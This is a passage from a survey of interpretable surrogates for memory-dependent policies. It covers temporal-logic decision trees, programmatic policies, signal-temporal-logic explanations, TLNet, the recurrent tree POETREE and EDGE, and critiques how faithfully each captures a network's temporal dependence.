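Most later trees with temporal tests still classify recordings. The algorithm in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) first finds a set of temporal formulas, then gives a standard tree-fitting method yes-or-no inputs that record whether each formula holds. *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) chooses the tree's shape, the formulas and their time limits together by solving one large optimization problem instead of searching node by node. In *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, Ghosh and Neider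 (2020) fit temporal formulas to recurrent networks, but they used no tree, and the networks only accepted or rejected whole sequences.

*dtControl2+ε* (2026) presents a program that produces trees for controllers with memory, though these controllers come from a verification tool, not a neural network. The tree's inputs are the current state and the controller's memory state. The memory states are numbers with no description, so a reader cannot tell from a test such as "is the memory state 4?" which past event matters.

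The closest work on neural policies uses short programs instead of trees. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) defined a small programming language whose programs take a history and return an action. Two of its operations refer to the past. "Peek" retrieves the observation from a chosen step, and "fold" combines a series of observations into one value, for example by adding them up. As in the trees of Lee and colleagues, a grammar restricts which programs are possible, and Verma and colleagues call this grammar a sketch.

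The method begins with a trained network and some of its episodes. It finds an initial program that imitates the network, then repeatedly examines similar programs and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. Between rounds, the current program acts in the environment and the network supplies the actions it would have taken, much as in DAgger. The search stops when the program's reward no longer improves.

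Verma and colleagues tested this on a car-racing simulator with 29 sensors. Their sketch allowed programs that switch between controllers of a standard engineering type, in which the action depends on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. For acceleration, the search found the following program, where rₜ is the engine speed at step t:

acceleration = 3.97 · (c − rₜ) + 0.01 · (sum of c − r over the last five steps) + 48.79 · (rₜ₋₁ − rₜ).

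The target c is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The program formally has a memory length of five, but it depends mainly on the current and previous readings. If the engine speed stays 0.1 below the target, the first term contributes 0.397 and the sum only 0.005. A drop of 0.01 since the previous step adds 0.488 through the last term.

This does not show that the network used the previous reading. The sketch put all three terms into every controller, so the search could only adjust their coefficients. The network is also described as choosing an action for each observation separately when it labelled the program's episodes. So a program can have temporal dependence even when the network it imitates has none.

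The program also drove quite differently from the network. It took 61.6 seconds per lap on the easier of two tracks, compared with 54.3 for the network, and 158.9 seconds on the harder one, compared with 109.7. Its steering varied about a quarter as much. On four tracks that neither had seen in training, the program finished the race and the network crashed every time. These are good results for Verma and colleagues, who used the network to guide their search for a racing program with a high reward, not an exact copy. But a surrogate that finishes where the network crashes is misleading to someone who wants to understand the network, because an explanation would be most useful in those situations.

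Several later methods also use programs but do not emphasize the past. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) alternate between improving a policy with neural methods and finding a program that imitates the result. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports simple programs that swing up a pendulum almost as well as the original network. In the more recent benchmark by Kohler and colleagues, the programs predict each action from the current state alone. It is therefore still largely unknown how well programs that take histories as input reveal the memory of a recurrent network.

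### Order, the choice of grammar, and counting

In the grammars described above, F over a whole record checks whether a condition holds at some step, and G checks whether it holds at every step. Both ignore the order of events, as does COUNT. Suppose a network treats a patient only if a positive test came after a fever. One patient has a fever and then a positive test, and another has them in the reverse order. F(fever) and F(positive) are true for both, so no tree built only from F, G and COUNT can separate them. Inputs that already describe change, such as an aircraft's vertical rate, reduce the problem but don't remove it.

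One solution is to let the grammar nest temporal operators. If F refers to the past, F(positive ∧ F(fever)) means that there was a positive test with a fever at or before it. Another is to add operators that refer to order directly. *Reelay* (2026) describes software for checking temporal formulas while a system runs, and the software's operators include "since". The formula "x since y" is true if y held at some point and x has held continuously from then until now.

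Sciavicco and Stan (2020), in *Knowledge Extraction with Interval Temporal Logic Decision Trees*, also classify whole recordings, using tests based on relations between intervals, such as "later than", "during" and "overlaps". A test might check for a later interval in which the temperature is above 38 for at least 80% of the steps. If such an interval exists, the next test down that branch refers to it, so a path through the tree can follow a sequence of events. On three of nine datasets, their trees matched or beat all the other methods in at least one of five settings. This is only modest evidence, because the best setting varied between datasets and each of those three test sets had just 24 to 26 recordings.

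Richer grammars are harder to search. When Verma and colleagues removed the sketch and allowed any program in their language, a twelve-hour search found none that could complete a race. But a narrow grammar limits what the tree can show. If tests in the medical example can look back at most one step, the best single test is F[0,1](positive), and the tree cannot show that the network uses an older result. *DiPRL* (2026) acknowledges a similar risk for its own programs, which have if-else statements but no loops or temporal operators. On a task that needs loops or temporal operators, the method may produce a readable program that performs worse than the best possible one.

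A partial check on whether a grammar is too limited is to fit one tree with it and another with a larger grammar that contains it, then compare how often each tree agrees with the network on held-out episodes. If the tree from the larger grammar agrees clearly more often, the network probably uses something that the smaller grammar cannot express. If the two trees agree equally often, both grammars may lack the same thing, or the search may have missed a better formula in the larger one.

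Standard linear temporal logic cannot express some rules. For example, a network might start treatment at the first positive test, stop at the second, start again at the third, and so on, so that its action depends on whether the number of positive tests so far is odd or even. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) note in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that linear temporal logic defines exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of sequences that one can describe by joining patterns in order and combining them with "and", "or" and "not", without an operator for unlimited repetition. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) gives the same result for the version of the logic that refers to the past of a finite sequence. The sequences with an odd number of positive tests do not form a star-free language, so neither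 version can express this rule. A decision tree that tests formulas of the logic cannot express it either, because the tree only combines them with "and", "or" and "not", which gives another formula of the same logic.

For histories up to a fixed length, a suitable formula does exist, but it can become very large. Roy, Fisman and Neider (2020) show in *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language* that a formula needs at least 2n distinct subformulas to distinguish a run of 2n repetitions from a run of 2n + 1. Distinguishing 100 positive tests in a row from 101, for example, takes at least 100 subformulas. They instead use a logic that includes regular expressions, which can describe unlimited repetition, so one short formula works for every n.

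One could also extend the grammar of Lee and colleagues, which allows user-defined functions, with a test for whether COUNT(positive) is odd. The tree would then need only one question, but whoever writes the grammar has to suspect beforehand that odd and even counts matter. A finite-state machine can represent the same rule with one state for even counts and one for odd, switching between them after each positive test result.

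## Temporal-logic formulas that describe a decision or a policy

A temporal formula can also serve as an explanation without a tree. It can explain a single decision, such as why an aircraft changed course, or describe how a policy behaves over whole episodes. Either kind of formula can include past events that the policy does not use, or omit events that it does use.

### Signal temporal logic

The formulas in the medical example refer to tests that are either positive or negative, whereas signal temporal logic, introduced by Maler and Nickovic in 2004, works with numerical measurements. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent definition. The basic statements, or predicates, compare a measurement with a threshold, and the temporal operators have time limits. These limits run forwards in time in the original logic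 and backwards in a past-time version, as in F[0,2](positive).

The logic also gives every formula a number, its robustness ρ. A formula with positive robustness is true, and one with negative robustness is false. The rules are:

- ρ(x > c) = x − c
- ρ(not φ) = −ρ(φ)
- ρ(φ and ψ) is the smaller of the two values, and ρ(φ or ψ) is the larger.
- ρ(F[a,b] φ) is the largest value of ρ(φ) in the interval, and ρ(G[a,b] φ) is the smallest.

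Suppose the medical test measures a concentration and counts as positive above 10. A patient's last three readings are 12.5, 8 and 6, so the robustness of "x > 10" is 2.5, −2 and −4 at the three steps. F[0,2](x > 10) has a robustness of 2.5 and is true, while G[0,2](x > 10) has a robustness of −4 and is false. The first formula remains true if every reading changes by less than 2.5.

This margin applies to the formula, and the network's decision can change within it. A network that learned a slightly wrong threshold of 12 would stop treating this patient if the highest reading fell by 0.6, even though the formula would still be true.

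### A formula for one decision

Chiu, Le Ny and David (2023), in *Temporal Logic Explanations for Dynamic Decision Systems Using Anchors and Monte Carlo Tree Search*, look for a formula about the input signal that makes a particular decision very likely. Chiu's thesis, *Explainability and reliability for automated dynamic decision systems* (2022), contains the article and its experiments. The method needs no access to the inside of the system. It starts from one recorded signal x₀ and the resulting decision f(x₀), generates many random variants z of the signal, and runs the system on them. Two quantities describe a formula φ:

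precision(φ) = P(f(z) = f(x₀) | z satisfies φ)

coverage(φ) = P(z satisfies φ)

A formula's precision is the share of the variants satisfying it that lead to the same decision as the original signal. Its coverage is the share of all variants that satisfy it. A formula is an anchor if it is true of the original signal and its precision reaches a chosen threshold, such as 98%. The method selects the anchor with the highest coverage.

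Take patient A, who received treatment because of a positive test two steps ago. If each test in the variants is positive with probability 0.2, some candidate formulas compare as follows:

| Formula | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always true | 48.8% | 100% |
| F[2,2](positive): the test two steps ago | 100% | 20% |
| F[0,2](positive): any of the last three tests | 100% | 48.8% |
| F[0,3](positive): any of the last four tests | 82.7% | 59.0% |

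With a threshold of 98%, the method should choose F[0,2](positive), which is the network's whole rule. With a threshold of 80%, it would choose F[0,3](positive) and overstate the memory length. The choice of formula also depends on the variants. If half of all tests are positive, even "any of the last five tests" has a precision of 90.3%, so it would pass a threshold of 90%. Chiu uses simple random variants and leaves the effect of this choice to future work.

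The candidates are conjunctions of simple conditions such as F[a,b](s > c) and G[a,b](s < c), all of them true of the original signal. There can be thousands of these conditions and far too many combinations to test. Chiu and his co-authors therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It starts from the formula that is always true and repeats four steps:

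1. Follow a path from the current formula to longer ones. At each point, choose the formula with the highest estimated precision plus an allowance for uncertainty, so that rarely tested formulas also get a chance.
2. On reaching an untested formula, add its extensions by one further condition to the search tree.
3. Generate a batch of variants, typically 256, and run the system on them.
4. Update the estimated precision of every formula on the path, using the variants that satisfy it.

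Once the estimates are accurate enough, the search selects one extension and continues from there until it finds an anchor. It then increases the coverage by loosening the formula as far as possible while keeping the precision above the threshold.

Chiu first tested the method on five alarms with known rules, all monitoring a simulated car. It recovered four rules exactly and the fifth almost exactly, taking between 22 minutes and seven hours per rule. One condition in the fifth rule was that the car exceeded 35 mph at some point in the first four seconds. The search initially found a formula in which the car stayed above 35 mph from second 4 to second 26, and only the loosening step led to the right condition. Both versions had a precision of 100%, so precision alone does not show which moments matter.

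The test on neural networks used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In the simulated encounter, the system advised a strong right turn for ten seconds and then changed to a weak one. To explain the change, the search considered the distance, angle and heading of the other aircraft over the previous four seconds. The variants came from simulations with different starting positions and headings. After about four hours, the search returned this formula, with times in seconds before the change:

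F[2,4](angle > 1.57) ∧ F[1,4](distance > 3,500)

The formula means that the other aircraft was behind and to the left at some point two to four seconds earlier, and more than 3,500 metres away at some point one to four seconds earlier. The first condition alone had a precision of 91.2%, and the two together reached 100%.

The formula refers only to the past, but each of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu receives only the current distance, angle, heading and speeds. The past directly influences the decision only through the previous advisory, which helps determine which network is used. Earlier measurements still predict the decision because the aircraft move smoothly. Their speeds add up to 400 metres per second, so an aircraft that was 3,500 metres away four seconds ago must still be at least 1,900 metres away. The formula predicts the advisory well, which was the aim, but it is not evidence that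 the networks have memory.

This method could test for memory by generating variants that share the current observation and differ only in earlier ones. For patient A, the current test would then always be negative. The always-true formula would have a precision of 36% and F[1,2](positive) a precision of 100%, which would show that the decision depends on earlier tests. For ACAS Xu, the variants would share the current measurements and the previous advisory. They would all lead to the same advisory, so the always-true formula would already have a precision of 100%, and adding past measurements could not improve it.

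### A formula for a whole policy

Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas use formulas to describe what a policy achieves over an episode. In *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2023), the formulas have the form

F(task) ∧ G(constraint),

which means that the policy completes a task at some point and respects a constraint throughout.

Yuasa and colleagues test each candidate formula by turning it into a reward and training a new policy on it. They then compare the action probabilities of the new policy and the original one in a sample of states, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. States in which the original policy gives one action a high probability count more. Choosing the formula that is true of the most trajectories (the sequences of states in each episode) would favour "catch-all" formulas, such as "at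 some point the robot reaches the goal, a hazard or a wall", which are true of almost any trajectory. The search changes one feature of the formula at a time, for example by negating a predicate or moving it from the task to the constraint, and keeps the change that gives the smallest divergence.

They tested the search on policies they trained on known formulas. In capture-the-flag, with 640 candidates, two of ten searches found the right formula, and each search examined only about 7% to 11% of the candidates. In a parking task with 96 candidates, three of eight searches succeeded. The right formula had the lowest divergence in both tasks, so keeping the best result from several searches gave the correct answer.

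The result was less clear for a robot trained on an ordinary reward. The best formula was "at some point the robot reaches the goal or is not touching the vase, and it never enters a hazard". The first part is true as soon as the robot is not touching the vase, so it conveys very little. The runner-up was "at some point the robot is not at the goal, and it is never in a hazard and touching the vase at the same time". The divergences were 3.0501 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.0504 × 10⁻⁴, too close to justify choosing between such different descriptions.

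This method cannot reveal temporal dependence. It compares policies one state at a time, and those policies choose their actions from the current state.

### Learning the formula from trajectories

Training a policy for every candidate formula takes a lot of computation. In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran instead train one small network, TLNet, to separate trajectories of the policy being explained from those of an agent that moves at random. This takes two to three minutes on average. The formula again has a task part and a constraint part, but each predicate now has a weight for its importance.

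TLNet's weights are the weights of the formula. Its input is the robustness of each predicate at each step, and its output is the robustness of the whole formula. Training makes this output positive for the policy's trajectories and negative for the random ones. Since a strict maximum would ignore the weights, TLNet replaces it with a weighted average that favours large values:

Σ wᵢ rᵢ exp(rᵢ/σ) / Σ wᵢ exp(rᵢ/σ).

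Here rᵢ is the robustness of part i, wᵢ is its weight, and σ controls how closely the average approximates the maximum. With σ = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, two parts joined by "or" with robustness 0.6 and −0.2 give 0.47 with equal weights and 0.08 with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Adding a minus sign in the exponents approximates the minimum instead, for "and" and G.

Without simplification, the formula would contain many predicates with small weights. TLNet shortens it in three ways:

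- Before training, a filter removes predicates that are always true, sometimes true and never true in nearly the same proportions of both sets of trajectories.
- During training, a penalty discourages the formula from using the same predicate in several places.
- After training, the program removes the smallest weight and retrains the network, and repeats this up to 20 to 34 times, depending on the task.

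In an ablation on one capture-the-flag scenario, omitting the last step reduced the accuracy from 95% to 78%.

The experiments covered five versions of capture-the-flag, a robot arm that pushes a block to a target, and a robot that drives to a goal while avoiding a chaser. For each policy, Yuasa and colleagues collected 500 trajectories and compared them with 500 random ones, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. They repeated the training ten times. Two of the baselines, NN-TLI and STONE, used the same network but simplified it differently. NN-TLI removes weights that do not affect accuracy, and STONE keeps only the three or five largest. The third baseline was a decision tree with unweighted temporal formulas. These were the most frequent results for the driving robot:

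| Method | Most frequent formula | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TLNet | Reaches the goal at some point and never meets the chaser | 97% |
| NN-TLI | Reaches the goal at some point | 96% |
| STONE | Reaches the goal at some point | 96% |
| Decision tree | Reaches the goal, the chaser or a hazard at some point | 98% |

TLNet gives the most sensible description. The decision tree is the most accurate, but its formula is true even if the robot runs into the chaser. The tree was at least as accurate as TLNet in all seven scenarios. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't reliably indicate a better explanation.

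Yuasa and colleagues add three other measures. Conciseness is higher when the formula has fewer predicates, as long as it has both a task and a constraint. Consistency measures how often repeated training gives the same formula, and strictness is higher when the formula uses "and" rather than "or". TLNet was the most concise in five of the seven scenarios and the strictest, or tied for strictest, in all seven, while the tree was more consistent in four. The published conciseness scores do not match the stated definition. TLNet's formula for the pushing task should score 0.75, but the published score is 0.42. All three measures concern the formula's form, so a short, stable and strict formula can still be wrong about the policy.

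The approximate minimum can also make a formula misleading. For the pushing task, STONE's formula was "the block is always at the target", which had 97% accuracy even though it is impossible, because the block starts elsewhere. This is probably because the approximation allows exceptions to "always". If the robustness is 0.6 at 180 steps and −0.2 at the other 20, the exact value of G is −0.2, but the approximation with σ = 0.5 gives 0.32, so the network treats the formula as true although it is false when read literally.

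In *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, Fronda and Abbas (2022) compared several ways of learning temporal formulas on four datasets. They too found that different formulas could classify the same data about equally well, and concluded that this makes it less reasonable to regard any of these formulas as an explanation.

### How the comparison changes the answer

A formula that separates two sets of trajectories depends on both, because it describes the difference between them. Yuasa and colleagues criticized classification methods for this in their earlier work, and the criticism also applies to TLNet. In one capture-the-flag scenario, they replaced the random agent used for comparison with one that always took the original policy's least likely action, and the results hardly changed. But neither agent is likely to play well, so the test does not show what would happen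 with a competent one. If both policies usually captured the flag, "captures the flag at some point" would no longer separate them.

The medical example shows how much the comparison can matter. Suppose the trajectories include both tests and treatments, and each episode contains one positive test followed by several negative ones. Here is one formula that separates the network from each of three other policies:

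| Comparison policy | Formula that is true only of the network |
| --- | --- |
| Never treats | The patient receives treatment at some point |
| Treats only if the current test is positive | At some point, the patient receives treatment while the test is negative |
| Treats if any of the last four tests was positive | Whenever the patient receives treatment, one of the last three tests was positive |

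All three formulas are correct, but only the last includes the network's time limit. The first does not show that the past matters. Such a comparison can reveal something about memory only if the other policy behaves much like the original but has less memory or a different kind of memory.

TLNet's filter could make this kind of comparison impossible. In the last row, both policies sometimes treat the patient and sometimes do not, and both encounter positive and negative test results. The filter would detect no difference between the policies in either predicate and would remove both predicates, even though the policies differ in when they treat.

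### The same trajectories with different memory

Even an ideal comparison cannot show how a policy uses its memory if another policy produces the same trajectories while using memory differently. Suppose the current observation includes a chart of the patient's last three test results. A reactive policy can use the chart to treat the patient if any of the three results is positive. A second policy can apply the same rule without the chart by storing the last three results in its hidden state as they arrive.

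As long as the charts are correct, both policies choose the same action at every step. Both satisfy

G(treat ↔ F[0,2](positive)),

where ↔ means "exactly when". Any other formula about their trajectories is also true of both or false of both, so no choice of comparison trajectories can separate them. Yet only the second policy has temporal dependence.

If a clerk accidentally erases a positive result from two steps ago and the other two results are negative, the first policy stops treatment but the second continues it.

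## Surrogates with a recurrent memory

The policy that reads the chart and the policy that stores the test results differ in what they carry from one step to the next. The surrogates described so far, such as window trees and temporal formulas, carry nothing, so they have to receive the relevant past again at every step. A recurrent decision tree has its own memory, which it updates with each observation. Pace and colleagues, whose simulated doctor was the source of the medical example, designed a recurrent decision tree called POETREE to describe how doctors make decisions.

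### How the tree uses its memory

At step t, the tree receives the current observation oₜ and the memory mₜ₋₁, a vector that it produced at the previous step. It receives no earlier observations, and its structure and weights are the same at every step.

Its splits are soft. An ordinary split sends each case down one branch, while a soft split gives each branch a probability. The probability of the right-hand branch is

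p = σ(w · oₜ + v · mₜ₋₁ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The weights w and v determine how much each measurement and each part of the memory counts, and b is a constant. Suppose a positive test is coded as 1 and a negative one as 0, and a split has a weight of 4 on the test, a constant of −2 and no other weights. A positive test then goes right with probability 88%, a negative one with probability 12%. Larger weights bring the split closer to a plain yes-or-no question. With soft splits, a small change in a weight changes the output smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust all the splits together, whereas CART has to fix them one at a time.

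The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, a memory vector for the next step and a prediction of the next observation. Every leaf has a nonzero probability, but the tree takes both its action and its next memory from the most probable leaf.

The medical rule fits in a tree with four leaves and three memory values. The memory here is the number of further negative tests through which treatment should continue, and it starts at 0.

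| Leaf | Current test | Memory from the previous step | Action | Memory for the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | positive | any | treat | 2 |
| 2 | negative | 2 | treat | 1 |
| 3 | negative | 1 | treat | 0 |
| 4 | negative | 0 | do not treat | 0 |

Patient A's positive test two steps ago set the memory to 2. The next negative test led to leaf 2 and the current one leads to leaf 3, so the patient still receives treatment. Patient C's positive test came one step earlier than Patient A's, so the memory has already fallen to 0 and Patient C receives no treatment.

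A window tree for this rule also has four leaves, so adding memory doesn't make the tree smaller here. Memory helps with rules that no window tree can represent, such as the earlier one that depends on whether the number of positive tests so far is odd or even. For that rule, a recurrent tree needs two memory values and four leaves, one for each combination of memory and test result.

### Training and growth

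The main part of the loss compares the leaves with the recorded action aₜ:

L = −Σₗ Pₗ log pₗ(aₜ).

Pₗ is the probability of reaching leaf l, and pₗ(aₜ) is the probability that leaf l gives the recorded action. Suppose the doctor treated a patient who reaches one leaf with probability 0.88 and another with probability 0.12, and that these leaves recommend treatment with probabilities 0.95 and 0.10. The loss is 0.32, and most of it comes from the second leaf. Averaging the two recommendations before taking the logarithm would give a loss of only 0.16. The formula therefore pushes the tree harder to send each patient clearly to one leaf, which suits a tree that will use only one leaf to choose each action. The choice mattered little on the Alzheimer's data described below, where the two versions matched 78% and 76% of the doctors' actions.

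Two further terms apply to the predicted observation. One penalizes its squared distance from the next real observation, and the other penalizes predictions that would lead the tree to a different action than the real observation does. The share of matched actions fell from 78% to 75% with only the squared-distance term added, and was 77% with both terms.

Pace and colleagues grow the tree during training:

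1. Start with a small tree and fit all its weights.
2. Replace a leaf with a split and two new leaves, which begin as slightly altered copies of the old one, and fit only these new parts.
3. Keep the split if predictions for a separate set of validation patients improve. Otherwise restore the leaf.
4. When no leaf benefits from another split, fit the whole tree again and remove the branches that few validation cases reach.

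Trees grown this way had about 40% fewer parameters than complete trees of the same depth, but training was unreliable. Some starting values led to no improvement, so the program restarted training whenever the loss stayed almost flat early on.

### Why the tree is a finite-state machine

In the standard version, each leaf holds a constant memory vector, and the next memory comes from one leaf. A tree with L leaves can therefore produce at most L different memory vectors, plus the one it starts with. The current memory and observation determine both the action and the next memory, so the tree is a Mealy machine, which is a finite-state machine whose output depends on both its state and its current input. The states are the memory vectors, and the outputs are the actions.

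The last leaf reached can also serve as the state. Each leaf has one most probable action, so this gives a Moore machine. For the medical rule, leaves 1 to 4 are the four states described earlier, from "positive now" to "nothing recent". The argument would fail if the tree combined the memories of all its leaves, weighted by probability, because the memory could then take infinitely many values.

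The bound makes the memory much smaller than its number of components suggests. For the Alzheimer's data, the memory vector had eight components, and the trees had an average depth of 3.3. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so after the first step its memory can distinguish at most eight situations, or three bits of information. Pace and colleagues found that using a single memory component reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The bound limits how many situations the tree can distinguish, but its memory can still depend on the whole history. The odd-or-even tree, for example, has two memory values, and its action depends on every test since the beginning.

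*Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses small decision trees to describe how a policy acts while its memory stays the same, and a Mealy machine to describe the switches between trees. The method starts from policies that already have a finite set of memory states, so it does not have to discover the memory from behaviour.

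The bound does not hold for the simulated patients, the only dataset with a known rule. Training with constant memories proved difficult there, so Pace and colleagues used leaves that compute the new memory from the old one:

mₜ = tanh(c + R mₜ₋₁),

where each leaf has its own vector c and matrix R. The four-leaf tree above shows that constant memories can represent the rule, so the difficulty presumably lay in the training. A split on the memory is useless until the leaves store something relevant, and storing it is useless until a split depends on it. Growing the tree one split at a time may never get past this point.

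A tree can represent rules with fewer leaves if its leaves update the old memory. Suppose a positive test sets the memory to 0.8 and each negative test halves it. The tree treats if the test is positive or the previous memory is above 0.3. When negative tests follow a positive one, the memory falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, so treatment lasts for two more steps, as the rule requires. This tree has three leaves, and lowering the threshold would extend the rule to the last ten tests without adding leaves. But the memory now takes a new value at each negative test, so the leaves no longer list the states. A reader has to work out which differences between values affect the action.

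### Tests on simulated and real patients

Besides the 1,000 simulated patients, Pace and colleagues used two sets of medical records. The first covers 1,625 patients in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, and the task is to predict at each visit whether the doctor orders a brain scan. The second covers 4,222 patients in intensive care for up to six time steps, and the task is to use eight measurements, such as temperature and white blood cell count, to predict whether they receive antibiotics.

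The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen treated case than to a randomly chosen untreated one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the medical example with 20% positive tests, a tree that uses only the current test scores 41% of the treated cases above the untreated ones and gives the other 59% the same score as the untreated ones. Its AUROC is 0.41 + 0.59/2, or about 0.70.

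| Model | Scans | Antibiotics | Simulated patients | Clinicians' rating out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree without memory | 0.53 | 0.50 | not reported | 9.3 |
| Recurrent tree | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 8.3 |
| Recurrent network | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.3 |

On both medical tasks, the recurrent tree did better than the tree without memory and matched the recurrent network to within the margin of error. On the simulated patients, it recovered the treatment rule almost perfectly, while INTERPOLE, an earlier method that describes decisions through an estimated belief about the patient's disease, reached only 0.84.

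A later comparison makes the results on real patients look weaker. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same patients and tasks and took POETREE's scores from the original paper. Its own recurrent network scored 0.72 for scans and 0.83 for antibiotics, so the network in the table above was probably a poor benchmark. For scans, even a single logistic regression scored 0.66, above the recurrent tree's 0.62.

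The scan task is also a poor test of memory. Each observation already includes the previous visit's scan result, or the fact that there was none, so even the tree without memory has some information about the past. Half of the patients had three visits or fewer. Deuschel and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each combination of visit number and patient features and reached 0.71, almost the same as their recurrent network. They concluded that earlier observations and actions add little on this task.

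For antibiotics, the past clearly matters, since logistic regression scored only 0.57 against the network's 0.83. Deuschel and colleagues found that the main influence was whether the patient had received antibiotics at the previous step. POETREE does not receive that action as input. Its memory comes from the leaf it reached, whether or not the doctor followed that leaf's recommendation, so if a doctor prescribes antibiotics against the tree's prediction, the memory does not directly record it. This may account for part of the gap between POETREE's 0.68 and the network's 0.83.

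Pace and colleagues left the action out because, they warn, models that treat past actions as ordinary inputs are prone to confounding, which can lead to the causal confusion described earlier. The omission should matter less when the tree imitates a neural network that always chooses its most probable action. That action is determined by the earlier observations, so a tree with enough memory could reconstruct it.

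These experiments did not include such a test of the tree. Its targets were the recorded decisions of doctors and a programmed rule, so the scores show that the method can learn decisions that depend on the past, but not that it is faithful to a network. Using the tree as a surrogate would only require replacing the doctors' actions with the network's in the training data. Pace and colleagues could not let the tree treat patients and ask a doctor to correct it, but a tree trained to imitate a network could act in a simulator and have the network correct it, as in DAgger.

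### Whether a reader can understand the memory

The clinicians' ratings come from five practising doctors in the UK, who scored how well they could understand each model's decisions. All five ranked the models in the same order. They compared the recurrent tree to how they rule out diagnoses and treatments one after another. For the recurrent network, they saw a table of patients with eight unexplained numbers per visit, which helps explain its rating of 0.3. The survey recorded the doctors' opinions but did not test whether they could predict a model's decisions.

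One objection is that the tree's memory is opaque too, because a vector such as (0.4, −0.9, 0.7) means nothing to a reader, whether it comes from a leaf or from a network. The clinicians liked the idea of moving from a leaf to the next tree but found the memory itself hard to interpret, particularly in the versions that update it from its previous value.

Pace and colleagues reply that the reader never has to look at the memory, because every question in the displayed tree is about a measured variable. At each step, the program adds the memory's contribution to the constant of each split, which gives b′ = b + v · mₜ₋₁. It then keeps only the measurement with the largest weight and turns the split into a threshold. If a split has a weight of 2 on the temperature and b′ is −76, the question becomes "is the temperature above 38 °C?". If the memory of an earlier infection adds 1 to b′, the threshold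 falls to 37.5 °C. The tree for antibiotics has a temperature threshold that shifts with the patient's history in this way. In the Alzheimer's data, a patient with early signs of impairment may get another scan after an acceptable result if the symptoms change, because the history makes the policy more cautious.

This display shows how the history changes the response to a new measurement, but hides which past event caused the change. The medical rule makes the gap plain:

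| Memory | Tree that the reader sees |
| --- | --- |
| 2 or 1 | Treat, whatever the test result |
| 0 | Treat if the test is positive |

Both trees are correct and use only the current test. A reader who follows one patient sees the first tree change into the second, but neither tree shows that a positive test three steps ago was the reason. To find the reason, the reader has to work out which leaf sets which memory value, as in the table of four leaves. This takes a few minutes when the memories are constant and there are few leaves. So the reply explains how a doctor responds to new information, which is what the clinicians asked, better than it explains which past inputs count.

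Simplifying the splits also lowers predictive performance. For scans, the AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.59 in the displayed tree, and for antibiotics the share of matched actions falls from 79.9% to about 76%. The doctors rated the simplified version, so the score of 8.3 and the AUROC of 0.62 belong to different trees.

Deuschel and colleagues object that the memory acts only as an additive constant. This is true of each split, where the history can move the threshold but not change the weight of a measurement. Across the whole tree, the history can do more, because a large enough shift sends every patient down one branch, where the later splits are different. Their own model goes further by using a recurrent network to set all the weights of a logistic regression at each step. For patients already on antibiotics, for example, a high creatinine level, which can indicate kidney damage, made a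 further prescription less likely. This model is easy to read at any one step, but the network that turns the history into weights is as opaque as the one in the doctors' survey.

### Ranking steps by their effect on the reward

A recurrent model can also describe a policy without imitating its actions. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) fits a model that predicts the final reward of an episode, such as a win or a loss, and ranks the time steps by their contribution to the prediction. Saulières groups it with methods that look for the parts of a sequence that matter most for reaching a goal. EDGE needs only recorded states, actions and rewards, so it works for any kind of policy.

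The model has three parts. A recurrent network reads the episode and produces a vector for each step, and a small further network turns the last of these into a vector for the whole episode. The vectors then go into a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A kernel k measures the similarity. Here it adds the similarity of two steps to the similarity of the episodes they belong to:

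k = α₁² k_step + α₂² k_episode.

The Gaussian process assigns one number fₜ to each step, and the last part of the model predicts the reward as a weighted sum, Σ wₜ fₜ. The size of wₜ is the importance of step t. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model uses one set of weights for each outcome.

These weights are the same in every episode. If step 120 ranks first for wins, it ranks first in every win, even if the decisive shot came at step 80 in one game and step 150 in another. To explain a single episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps the kernel marks as similar to the top-ranked ones. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method, AIRS, that ranks the steps of a single episode directly.

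The fidelity test checks whether the highly ranked steps really affect the reward:

1. Take the K highest-ranked steps of an episode and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of this run.
3. Choose random actions during the run.
4. Let the policy finish the episode, and measure how much the final reward has changed.

The score is log(l/T) − log(|d|/d_max), where l is the length of the run, T the length of the episode, d the change in reward and d_max the largest possible change. Lower is better. A run of ten random steps in a 200-step episode scores −2.3 if it changes the reward by half of d_max. A run of two random steps that changes the reward by a tenth of d_max gets the same score, so the measure favours short runs even when their effect is small.

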